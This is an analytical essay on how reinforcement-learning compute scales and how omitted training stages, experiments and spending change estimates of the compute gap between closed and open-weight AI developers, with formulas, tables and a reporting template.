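In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to study how a model's results improve during reinforcement learning. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose answers a program can check. By default, each training step covered 48 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate (the average share of correct attempts) on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection.

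They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

pass rate = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate the run approaches as compute grows. M is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. One set of experiments gave a B of about 2 for ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend. At that value, doubling the compute from M to 2M raises the share of the total gain achieved from 50% to 80%. Two more doublings raise it to 94% and then 98%. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it but adds only about 4% of the total gain.

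The curve predicted the later part of long runs well. For the largest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extrapolated to 100,000, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, they extrapolated from 16,000 chip-hours to 45,000. These extrapolations covered increases of 2 and 2.8 times, whereas OpenAI claimed a tenfold increase between o1 and o3. The equation also assumes that the model and training problems stay fixed, so it cannot predict what a larger model or harder problems would add.

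The choice of curve also affects the predicted ceiling. Scaling laws for pretraining are usually power laws. A power law fitted to the same 8-billion-parameter run from 1,500 to 50,000 chip-hours predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 chip-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74, which was still too high.

Training recipes that use equal amounts of compute can have different performance ceilings. In an early version of the ScaleRL recipe, calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without changing the number of operations, so the FLOP count would be the same. The gain is well above the error margin of 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs. In the finished recipe, however, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so its benefit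 depends on the rest of the recipe. Some recipes also outperform others at small compute budgets but do worse at large ones.

The starting model matters at least as much. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that model used. Allowing answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling.

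All these curves measure compute in chip-hours, which are a poor substitute for FLOP. In the runs on 80 chips, 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as updating on it. If both groups worked through the same tokens in the same time, each generating chip performed about a twelfth as many FLOP per hour as each updating chip. Dropping some rollouts before the update would narrow the difference. Chip-hours also include time spent waiting, so a method that reduces waiting looks more efficient on these curves even if it needs just as many FLOP. Reduced waiting was the main advantage of the system Khatri and colleagues chose for running generation and updates in parallel.

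### Dividing a fixed budget between stages

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested whether a FLOP is worth the same in every training stage, in which case it would not matter how a developer divided a fixed compute budget. They used chess, which requires little enough compute for many complete training runs. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play. They then trained four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

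For each compute budget, the researchers compared shorter pretraining followed by more reinforcement learning against longer pretraining followed by less. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total FLOP for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weaker starting model at small budgets, while further pretraining had diminishing returns at larger ones.

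Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀)

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, C is the reinforcement-learning compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C adds g to the score, so a FLOP added after such an increase raises the score only a tenth as much as one added before it. Pretraining lowers the loss, which raises the score at any given C, and training on more tokens also increases g, so the model gains more from reinforcement learning. Because of this interaction, no single ratio converts pretraining FLOPs into equivalent reinforcement-learning FLOPs.

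Combining the formula with a scaling law for pretraining gives reinforcement learning a best share of about 20% of compute at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. These estimates are less certain than the 5% to 32% range, which comes from actual runs. The formula approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve with a straight line and has no ceiling, so it would overrate reinforcement learning in a run close to saturation. The calculation also stops at 10²¹ FLOP, several thousand times less compute than pretraining a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes.

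The best share also depends on how one scores the model. The figures above use pass@1, which counts only the first answer. Under pass@16, a model succeeds if any of 16 attempts is correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning barely improved the larger chess models and sometimes made them slightly worse, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) reach a different answer mathematically. In their model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always takes the largest share. The model uses very simple networks in place of a language model. In pretraining, a linear network learns which directions in the data carry useful information, and is then frozen. A single-layer classifier then learns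 to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. During supervised fine-tuning, it receives a label for every decision, though some labels are wrong. During reinforcement learning, it learns only from episodes in which all its decisions are correct. With six decisions per episode, that happens 1.6% of the time if it guesses at random and 53% of the time once it gets 90% of individual decisions right.

Supervised fine-tuning gets the classifier past the early period when rewards are rare. It also lowers the error that reinforcement learning eventually reaches, so with a larger budget, adding fine-tuning can help more than adding reinforcement learning. The chess study could not have found this pattern, because Shen and colleagues used one fixed fine-tuning recipe and divided the remaining compute between only two stages.

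Two more assumptions favour pretraining in the theoretical model. The pretrained network stays frozen, so neither later stage can make up for what it failed to learn. The amount of compute used for pretraining is also partly arbitrary. Patel and colleagues assume 1,000 training updates, each on the full dataset, but the benefit in their equations depends only on the amount of data. Assuming 500 updates would halve the compute without changing what the network learns. Pretraining's large share of compute in this model is therefore weak evidence about language models.

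The best split also depends on label quality. More compute should go to reinforcement learning as the share of wrong labels rises, and supervised fine-tuning is the better choice when all labels are correct. But the calculation excludes the resources needed to obtain good labels. If a developer's worked examples come from another model, those resources include the compute used to generate this synthetic data, and counting it could shift the best split back towards reinforcement learning.

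The two results may not conflict. In both, reinforcement learning's share of compute rises at first, and pretraining gets most of the compute. But the budgets are hardly comparable. One of the theoretical comparisons uses the equivalent of about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP for a simulation with 1,000-dimensional data, while the chess models' reinforcement learning alone took between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP. A later fall in reinforcement learning's share could lie beyond the range that Shen and colleagues tested, or it could be a product of the simpler model.

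Neither group tested its best percentage split on ordinary text, but both found support for part of the mechanism in language models. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and found that longer pretraining again led to better and faster reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues confirmed in an existing model of the same size that supervised fine-tuning shortens the slow start.

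### Mid-training as an alternative

Zhang and colleagues held pretraining fixed and divided the remaining compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Their 100-million-parameter model had learned arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The researchers compared mid-training alone, reinforcement learning alone, and three mixtures that gave reinforcement learning 20%, 50% or 80% of the compute.

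The best mixture depended on the difficulty of the test. The 20% mixture gave the best pass@1 on new problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the 80% mixture did best on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than anything in either stage. Combining the stages also beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

The compute budgets may not have been equal. Full mid-training used 1 billion tokens, while full reinforcement learning lasted 100 steps, which equals 2.1 billion tokens of ordinary training if every rollout ran to the maximum length. The budgets match only if the average rollout was about half that length. If rollouts were longer than that, the advantage of heavy reinforcement learning on the hardest problems could partly reflect extra compute, and the result for the 20% mixture would be stronger than it looks.

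A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning cannot always replace pretraining. They presented the same kinds of arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When pretraining included no examples from a setting, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning did not teach the model to solve harder problems there. It did teach the model to solve them when simple examples from that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, so the value of the reinforcement-learning compute depended on a small amount of relevant pretraining.

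| Study | Models and task | Stages that compete for compute | Best share for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 20 million to 680 million parameters, chess puzzles | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Rises from 5% to 32% for the smallest model |
| Patel and colleagues | Single-layer networks, yes-or-no decisions | Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Rises, then falls |
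| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million parameters, synthetic arithmetic | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | 20% near the training range, 80% on the hardest problems |

### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord compares using compute for reinforcement learning with using it to let a finished model reason for longer. From benchmark data on OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute produces the same gain as 100 times as much compute per answer. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score on the AIME mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

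He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to use long reasoning. In his comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 percentage points higher than its presumed base model on difficult maths problems. He attributes six of those points to better answers at the same length and the other 28 to reasoning that was up to 30 times longer. If he is right, training compute is only part of the cost of the improvement, because the developer also pays for the longer reasoning with every answer.

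The poor scaling of reinforcement learning mattered little when it used far less compute than pretraining. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord's longer essay on the subject combines the result with estimates that 100 times as much pretraining improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Matching that gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, because his conversion squares the increase in compute per answer. Squaring also magnifies any error in the estimate. If the right factor were 300 instead of 1,000, the required increase would be 90,000-fold, less than a tenth as large.

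Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for long enough, longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice. But it says the data on reinforcement learning is limited, and that methods have likely become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The ScaleRL experiments make this plausible, since changes to the training recipe made models learn faster and raised the performance they eventually reached. The experiments also suggest that Ord's straight-line trends cannot continue indefinitely, because the gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems eventually almost stop.

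Scaling may be poor partly because answers get longer during training. In R1-Zero's run, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. A developer could limit this by capping answer length, although the ScaleRL results suggest that a low cap also lowers the best performance that training can reach.

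Epoch AI also objects that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would have made possible. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, where reinforcement learning raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by up to 42%. The chess results are more mixed. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. It also reinforced wrong moves, which helps explain why the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts (pass@16) hardly improved. Both studies used small models on narrow tasks, so they show that new abilities are possible but not how common such abilities are in commercial models.

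### When to use a single total

A single FLOP total is a sound measure of how much arithmetic a developer performed. A regulator can use it for a legal threshold, and an analyst can use it to check whether a company had enough chips for a training run, even if some FLOPs are more productive than others. Chip-hours are better for estimating energy or cost, since rollouts run at low utilisation.

The sum of pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute is a reasonable measure of capability for models with similar pretraining, similar reinforcement-learning methods and a similar split between the two. There is also a theoretical case for using the sum when developers divide their compute well. At the best split, a small amount of extra compute raises the score equally in either stage, since otherwise moving compute from one stage to the other would raise it further. But the best split depends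 on the task and how it is scored, and outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial developer is close to it.

Even a correct total for training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do, including when reinforcement learning is a small share of it. In Epoch AI's rough example for GPT-5, $2 million of post-training with new methods saves $180 million of pretraining, or about $90 for each dollar spent. Applying the same factor of 90 to a much longer run would be just as misleading, because later reinforcement learning adds less.

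Analysts should report compute for each training stage separately when models divide their compute differently, or when one developer trained the base model and another did the reinforcement learning. Besides FLOP and chip-hours, a useful record would include the maximum rollout length, the kinds of tasks used, and the pass rate at several points during reinforcement learning. Pass rates help because two runs of equal size can differ greatly in value if one was still improving when it ended and the other stopped improving halfway through.

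## How the omissions change estimates of the gap

Missing compute changes the measured gap between a closed and an open-weight model only if one model's figure leaves out a larger proportion than the other's. Company spending suggests that figures for final training runs understate the gap in total development compute, although this estimate covers only one closed developer. On the available evidence, omitting reinforcement learning alone could overstate the gap slightly or understate it by a factor of almost three.

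### The correction

Analysts can correct a reported gap with the uncounted ratio of each model's figure:

true ratio = reported ratio × (1 + closed uncounted ratio) ÷ (1 + open uncounted ratio)

If the ratio of uncounted to counted compute is the same for both models, the omissions don't change the relative gap, however large that ratio is. The table starts from a reported fivefold gap. In the second row, the closed model's figure leaves out as much compute as it includes, and the open-weight model's figure leaves out a tenth as much as it includes. The third row swaps these values.

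| Closed uncounted ratio | Open uncounted ratio | True ratio | Lag at fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as open | Same as closed | 5 | 1.0 years |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.4 years |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.6 years |

The corrections multiply when a comparison extends from pretraining to final runs and then to all development compute. Suppose reinforcement learning turns a fivefold pretraining gap into a 9.1-fold gap in final runs, as in the second row. If the closed developer uses nine times as much compute on other research as on its final run, and the open-weight developer uses four times as much, their total development compute is 10 and 5 times that of their final runs, respectively. The second correction is therefore 10 ÷ 5, or 2, which makes the gap in development compute about 18-fold.

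Small differences in the ratio of uncounted to counted compute have little effect on the gap. If the uncounted compute equals 5% of one figure and 16% of the other, including it changes the gap by about 10%, far less than the error in most compute estimates.

### Converting the gap into time

Analysts can also express a compute gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the leaders used as much compute as the follower uses now:

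lag in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The lags in the table are based on Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used in the most compute-intensive training runs grows fivefold a year. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, errors in the gap look smaller when expressed as time. Increasing the gap from 5 times to 9.1 times adds only about four and a half months.

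The growth rate used to convert a compute gap into a time lag must cover the same kinds of compute as the gap, because the ratio of uncounted to counted compute changes over time. If the leaders' pretraining compute triples in a year while their reinforcement learning compute rises from 10% to 100% of pretraining, the total compute in their final runs grows by a factor of 3 × 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 5.5. At that rate, a 9.1-fold gap in final runs is equivalent to a lag of 1.3 years. Using the growth of pretraining alone would give two years.

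The growth rate must also describe the right models, because the choice between the largest and the best models affects the lag more than any correction in the table does. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the 2.5 years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs had grown much faster, but they didn't always produce the best models. Threefold growth in 2.5 years is about 1.55-fold a year, and at that rate a fivefold gap is a lag of 3.7 years.

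### The gap in company spending

The spending figures that Denain and Wu give for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai show how the gap changes with the boundary.

| OpenAI's spending compared with | Final training runs | All research and development compute | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 15 times | 35 times | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 18 times | 23 times | 1.3 |

The formula gives the same results. OpenAI's uncounted ratio is 9.4 and MiniMax's is 3.4, so the MiniMax correction is 10.4 ÷ 4.4, or 2.4. Z.ai's ratio is 7.1, so its correction is 10.4 ÷ 8.1, or 1.3.

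The gap in total spending is more reliable than the gap in final-run spending because it does not require an estimate for any single model. The estimate of MiniMax's final-run spending depends heavily on the training cost of its video model, Hailuo 02. If that model cost $51 million to train, OpenAI spent seven times as much on final runs as MiniMax did. If it cost $5 million, OpenAI spent 21 times as much. In both cases, OpenAI's total spending is 35 times MiniMax's. The final-run gap also depends on release dates. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a few months later, its training run would have counted as unreleased work, and the gap would have been about threefold.

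The spending figures cover different periods: OpenAI's is for 2024, while MiniMax's twelve months began nine months later and Z.ai's began six months later. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's research and development compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If it grew smoothly, OpenAI spent about $7.8 billion in MiniMax's period and $6.7 billion in Z.ai's, which widens the gap to about 55-fold for MiniMax and 31-fold for Z.ai. The gap between final training runs may have changed less, because GPT-4.5 falls inside all three release windows.

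These figures are also in dollars, not FLOP, and experiments tend to run at lower utilisation than final runs. If all three companies paid similar prices for similar chips and ran their other work at half the utilisation of final runs, the 35-fold gap with MiniMax would be about 32-fold in FLOP. The gap with Z.ai would still be about 23-fold.

The lag implied by the 35-fold gap depends heavily on the growth rate used to calculate it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows OpenAI's cloud compute spending, including the cost of serving users, rising about 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025.

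| Growth rate | Per year | Lag for a 35-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and development compute spending | 1.8 times | 6.0 years |
| OpenAI's cloud compute spending | 2.4 times | 4.1 years |
| OpenAI's computing power at year-end | About 4 times | 2.6 years |
| Largest training runs across the industry | 5 times | 2.2 years |

Only the first rate has the same scope and unit as the gap. The six-year result is still too weak to use as a forecast, because it assumes that a growth rate measured over one year held for much longer, and because a dollar buys more computation each year. A lag of 2.2 years would be wrong because calculating it means dividing a gap in dollars of research spending by the growth of FLOP in single runs.

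### Other companies and later years

A second comparison, using Anthropic, covers dates that are closer together. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on research and development compute at $4.1 billion in 2025, compared with $142 million at MiniMax in the first nine months and $183 million at Z.ai in the first six. If the two Chinese companies had kept spending at the same rate all year, Anthropic would have spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. The true ratios were probably lower, since both companies were growing and would have spent more later in the year.

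This comparison also shows that an estimate can count too much compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, including the compute used to run models for customers. With research and development compute alone, scaled up in the same way, the ratio is about seven. Total compute exaggerates the research advantage of a company with many customers, because serving them takes a great deal of compute.

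R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development expense at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. For the same six months, Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives 2.13 billion yuan, or $317 million in Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*, and MiniMax reported $297 million. On these figures, Anthropic spent 31 times as much as Z.ai and 33 times as much as MiniMax, but the totals include salaries, so the ratios don't compare compute spending alone.

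Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax can have spent more on research compute than on all research and development. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal purposes, which is 19 times Z.ai's research and development expense and 20 times MiniMax's. The gap in compute must be at least that large, unless internal use accounts for much of Anthropic's figure.

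The difference in research and development spending has also grown quickly. Anthropic's expense rose about fivefold in a year, while Z.ai's rose 34% and MiniMax's rose 139%. A year earlier, the same ratios were about eight and 16. Anthropic has not published the compute of its final runs, so it is unclear from the accounts whether final-run figures understated the gap by more in 2026 than before.

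### Evidence that the figures understate the gap

The leading closed developers very likely use more reinforcement learning and run more experiments than open-weight developers in absolute terms. But pretraining figures understate the gap in final runs only if the leaders also use more reinforcement learning relative to pretraining.

xAI's claim about Grok 4 would meet that condition. If its reinforcement learning matched its pretraining, and an open-weight rival's post-training took 10% to 16% as much as pretraining, as for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3, pretraining figures understate the gap by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. Epoch AI's assumed maximum for GPT-5, twice as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, gives a factor of up to 2.7. But Epoch AI's minimum for GPT-5 was 10%, and xAI's wording is loose enough that Grok 4's share could also have been that low. Compared with an open-weight model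 at 16%, pretraining figures would then overstate the gap by about 5%.

The evidence on experiments is better because it comes mostly from company accounts. OpenAI's ratio of uncounted to counted compute is 9.4, which is higher than the ratios for MiniMax, Z.ai and Olmo 3 (4.6, measured in chip-hours). All three comparisons suggest that current estimates understate the gap, by factors of 1.3 to 2.4. Denain and Wu also give a reason to expect this, which is that a company that learns from the leaders can skip some of their failed attempts.

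However, all three comparisons use OpenAI as the leader, so an error in its figure would affect them all. If OpenAI's reasoning models took much more compute than Epoch AI assumed, final runs could have accounted for 15% of its spending instead of 9.6%. The correction would then fall to 1.5 for MiniMax and 0.8 for Z.ai, so final-run figures would overstate the gap for Z.ai. Final-run figures likely understate the gap for MiniMax and Olmo 3, but whether they do for Z.ai is close to uncertain.

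### Evidence for an overstatement or a small effect

Open-weight models often use less pretraining compute, so the same amount of post-training increases their total by a larger percentage. Suppose a closed model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, an open-weight model took 4 × 10²⁴, and each developer added 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning. Counting the reinforcement learning raises the closed model's total by 2% and the open-weight model's by 25%, so the gap falls from the reported factor of 12.5 to 10.2.

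Open-weight models would need much more post-training to halve a reported gap. If the closed model's uncounted compute were 10% of its pretraining compute, the open-weight model's would have to be 120%. No open-weight developer has reported post-training close to that level. Even if specialist models raised the open-weight share to 40%, the gap would fall by only about a fifth. Cursor reported more post-training than pretraining for Composer 1.5, but Composer is a closed model, so counting only its base model's compute would understate the closed side.

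Generating synthetic data also tends to add proportionally more compute to small models. It probably took 10% to 25% as much compute as pretraining for Nvidia's small Nemotron 3 Nano, and less than 8% for the much larger Ultra. If a closed model resembled Ultra and an open-weight model resembled Nano, leaving out this compute would overstate the gap by up to 25%. But both are open-weight Nvidia models, so the difference between them reflects size rather than whether a developer is open-weight or closed.

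When a follower trains on a leader's outputs, generating those outputs usually takes very little compute. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer R1's abilities to smaller models. Generating them took 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at two FLOP per token for each of R1's 37 billion active parameters. That is about 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain R1's base model. Yet Epoch AI thinks such training might reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, so adding the compute for generating the outputs to a total would reflect almost none of their value. Their value also depends on access, since leaders can keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

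Some evidence suggests that the omitted compute has little effect on how models perform. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead, given the differences in compute for training and research. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in some fields, including six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

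The compute gap can be large even when the lag in benchmark scores is short. Epoch AI lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, a ratio of about 16. At fivefold yearly growth, that ratio equals a lag of 1.7 years, about five times the four-month lag in benchmark scores. Better algorithms, ideas from published research and training on leaders' outputs can all explain part of the difference between the two lags. Chinese open-weight developers also focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American companies do, according to Interconnects. The benchmark lag therefore provides little evidence on whether compute figures leave out more for closed models than for open ones.

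Efficiency gains do not necessarily favour the follower either. Epoch AI points out that if both sides benefit equally from a new method, a tenfold gap between them remains tenfold. Some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind most current language models), bring larger gains at larger scales.

### When the two figures have different boundaries

The correction formula assumes that both figures cover the same stages, but published figures often don't. If the closed model's figure includes post-training and the open-weight model's does not, the reported ratio is higher than it would be if both figures included post-training or both left it out. An analyst can divide the reported ratio by (1 + open uncounted ratio) to get the gap in final runs, or by (1 + closed uncounted ratio) to get the gap in pretraining.

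Epoch AI's data on open-weight and closed models probably contains pairs in which the closed model's figure includes post-training and the open-weight model's figure omits some of it. It lists 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released three months apart, although the later model scored about three points higher on the Capabilities Index. Either the extra training took too little compute to change the rounded figure, or the figure leaves it out. Epoch AI marks its figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 as speculative, and it presumably includes post-training, as Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the model did.

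The GPT-5 estimate is 15 times the GLM-4.7 estimate. If GPT-5's reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much compute as its pretraining, its pretraining took between 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 5 to 14 times GLM-4.7's pretraining compute. If the GLM-4.7 estimate leaves out post-training equal to 10% of pretraining, GPT-5's final run used about 14 times as much compute as GLM-4.7's. On these assumptions, the ratio of 15 is slightly too high for final runs and could be up to three times too high for pretraining.

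Including post-training only in the lower estimate makes the gap look too small. Epoch AI compared an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, a tenfold difference. The R1 figure appears to include post-training, since it is above the 3 × 10²⁴ for R1's base model. For o1, Epoch AI assumed that the base was GPT-4o and that post-training was relatively small. The base models alone differ by a factor of about 13. DeepSeek's published chip-hours put R1's post-training at 5.5% of pretraining, and Epoch AI has elsewhere assumed 1% to 30% for OpenAI's o-series. With those shares, o1's final training run would have used about 12 to 16 times as much compute as R1's.

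When only one figure includes post-training, the safest correction is to subtract it from that figure. Adding an estimate of post-training to the other figure also works, but it requires a new assumption about a model for which no data exist. Where neither is possible, a range covering both consistent ratios (with post-training counted for both models or for neither) is less misleading than the single mixed ratio.

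### Models with another company's base

Comparisons are even harder when one company pretrains a base model and another continues the training. The base accounts for only about 15% of the compute used to train Cursor's Composer 2.5, a closed model. If that base is Kimi K2.5, as it was for Composer 2, then Composer 2.5's total is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, given Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5.

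A database that recorded only the base model's training compute would show no gap between Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5, but their full totals differ by a factor of 6.7. Cursor added about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals Epoch AI's estimate for all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training, so Composer 2.5 is much more than a light adaptation of a public model.

At the other extreme, Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra added only about 0.3% to Meta's pretraining compute. Comparing Ultra's full total with a closed model's total attributes Meta's compute to Nvidia. Leaving out Meta's pretraining would understate the compute needed to build Ultra from scratch by a factor of hundreds.

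Both totals are valid, but for different purposes. A model's total should include the compute used to train its base, whoever trained it. In a comparison of companies, the base should be counted once, under the company that trained it. Similarly, Denain and Wu do not count a base again when its developer also releases a fine-tuned version. If GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 share a base, its 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP should therefore be counted only once in Z.ai's total.

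### Choosing a boundary

An estimate of the compute needed to replicate a model starts with the final training run and adds the compute needed to regenerate any private training data. It leaves out most of the original developer's experiments, because the replicator already knows which design worked. Some experiments will still be necessary, since technical reports omit details and new hardware needs its own testing. If the base model is public, the replicator doesn't have to train it. Repeating Nvidia's reinforcement learning on Ultra would take 10²³ FLOP, but only because Meta released the base model's parameters.

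To rival a developer, a company must be able to produce the next model as well as the current one, so the relevant total is all research and development compute over the same period. The 23-fold and 35-fold gaps in that total between OpenAI and the two Chinese companies are therefore more informative than the 15-fold and 18-fold gaps in final runs. A follower might need fewer experiments than the leader, so the larger gaps may overstate its disadvantage. The total should exclude compute for serving customers, although a company could move some of those chips to research.

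Whether omitted compute changes a model's legal status depends on how far the model's own figure is from the threshold and which work the law counts, not on its ratio to another model's figure. By the parameter estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and would need about 3% more to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. At 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, about 600 billion rollout tokens would make up the difference. Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, is at 5.8 × 10²⁴ and would need 72% more, so an omission large enough to put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the threshold could leave Kimi K2.5 below it.

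Even if V4-Pro's post-training used 10% as much compute as its pretraining, the model might not cross the limit, because much of that compute could have gone into training specialist teachers, which the European rules probably exempt.

None of these totals alone is a reliable measure of what a model can do, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning and a FLOP of pretraining improve a model by different amounts.

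### A template for reporting the gap

A comparison that lists each stage separately lets readers choose which stages to count. Each entry needs a range, a unit and a note on whether the developer stated the figure, an analyst calculated it or somebody assumed it. The entry should also name the company that did the work, if that was not the model's developer, and flag data or teacher models that several models share.

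The example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5. It fixes GPT-5's pretraining compute at 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier median estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole training run.

| Stage | DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | GPT-5 (closed) | Closed ÷ open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and continued training | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (calculated; excludes additions for V3.1) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (outside estimate) | 11 |
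| Post-training | 3 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (developer's minimum of 10%; assumed maximum of 40%) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (assumed 10% to 200%) | 3 to 230 |
| Final training run | 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 to 30 |
| Synthetic data generation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Experiments and unreleased models | Unknown | Unknown for this model; about $9 billion for all OpenAI research and development compute in 2025, including final runs (projected) | Unknown |

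The range for final runs combines opposite extremes, so values near either end are less likely than those in the middle. It is far narrower than the range for post-training because pretraining makes up most of the open-weight model's total and, in most scenarios, most of the closed model's. Better data on GPT-5's reinforcement learning would narrow the range for final runs most. If post-training were 10% of pretraining for both models, the ratio would be about 11. Raising only GPT-5's post-training to 100% of pretraining would increase the ratio to about 20.

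Unknown stages should stay marked as unknown. Entering zero for both models' experiments would mean assuming that neither developer ran any and treating the final-run ratio as the ratio of development compute. Between OpenAI and MiniMax, the final-run ratio was 15 and the development-compute ratio was 35.
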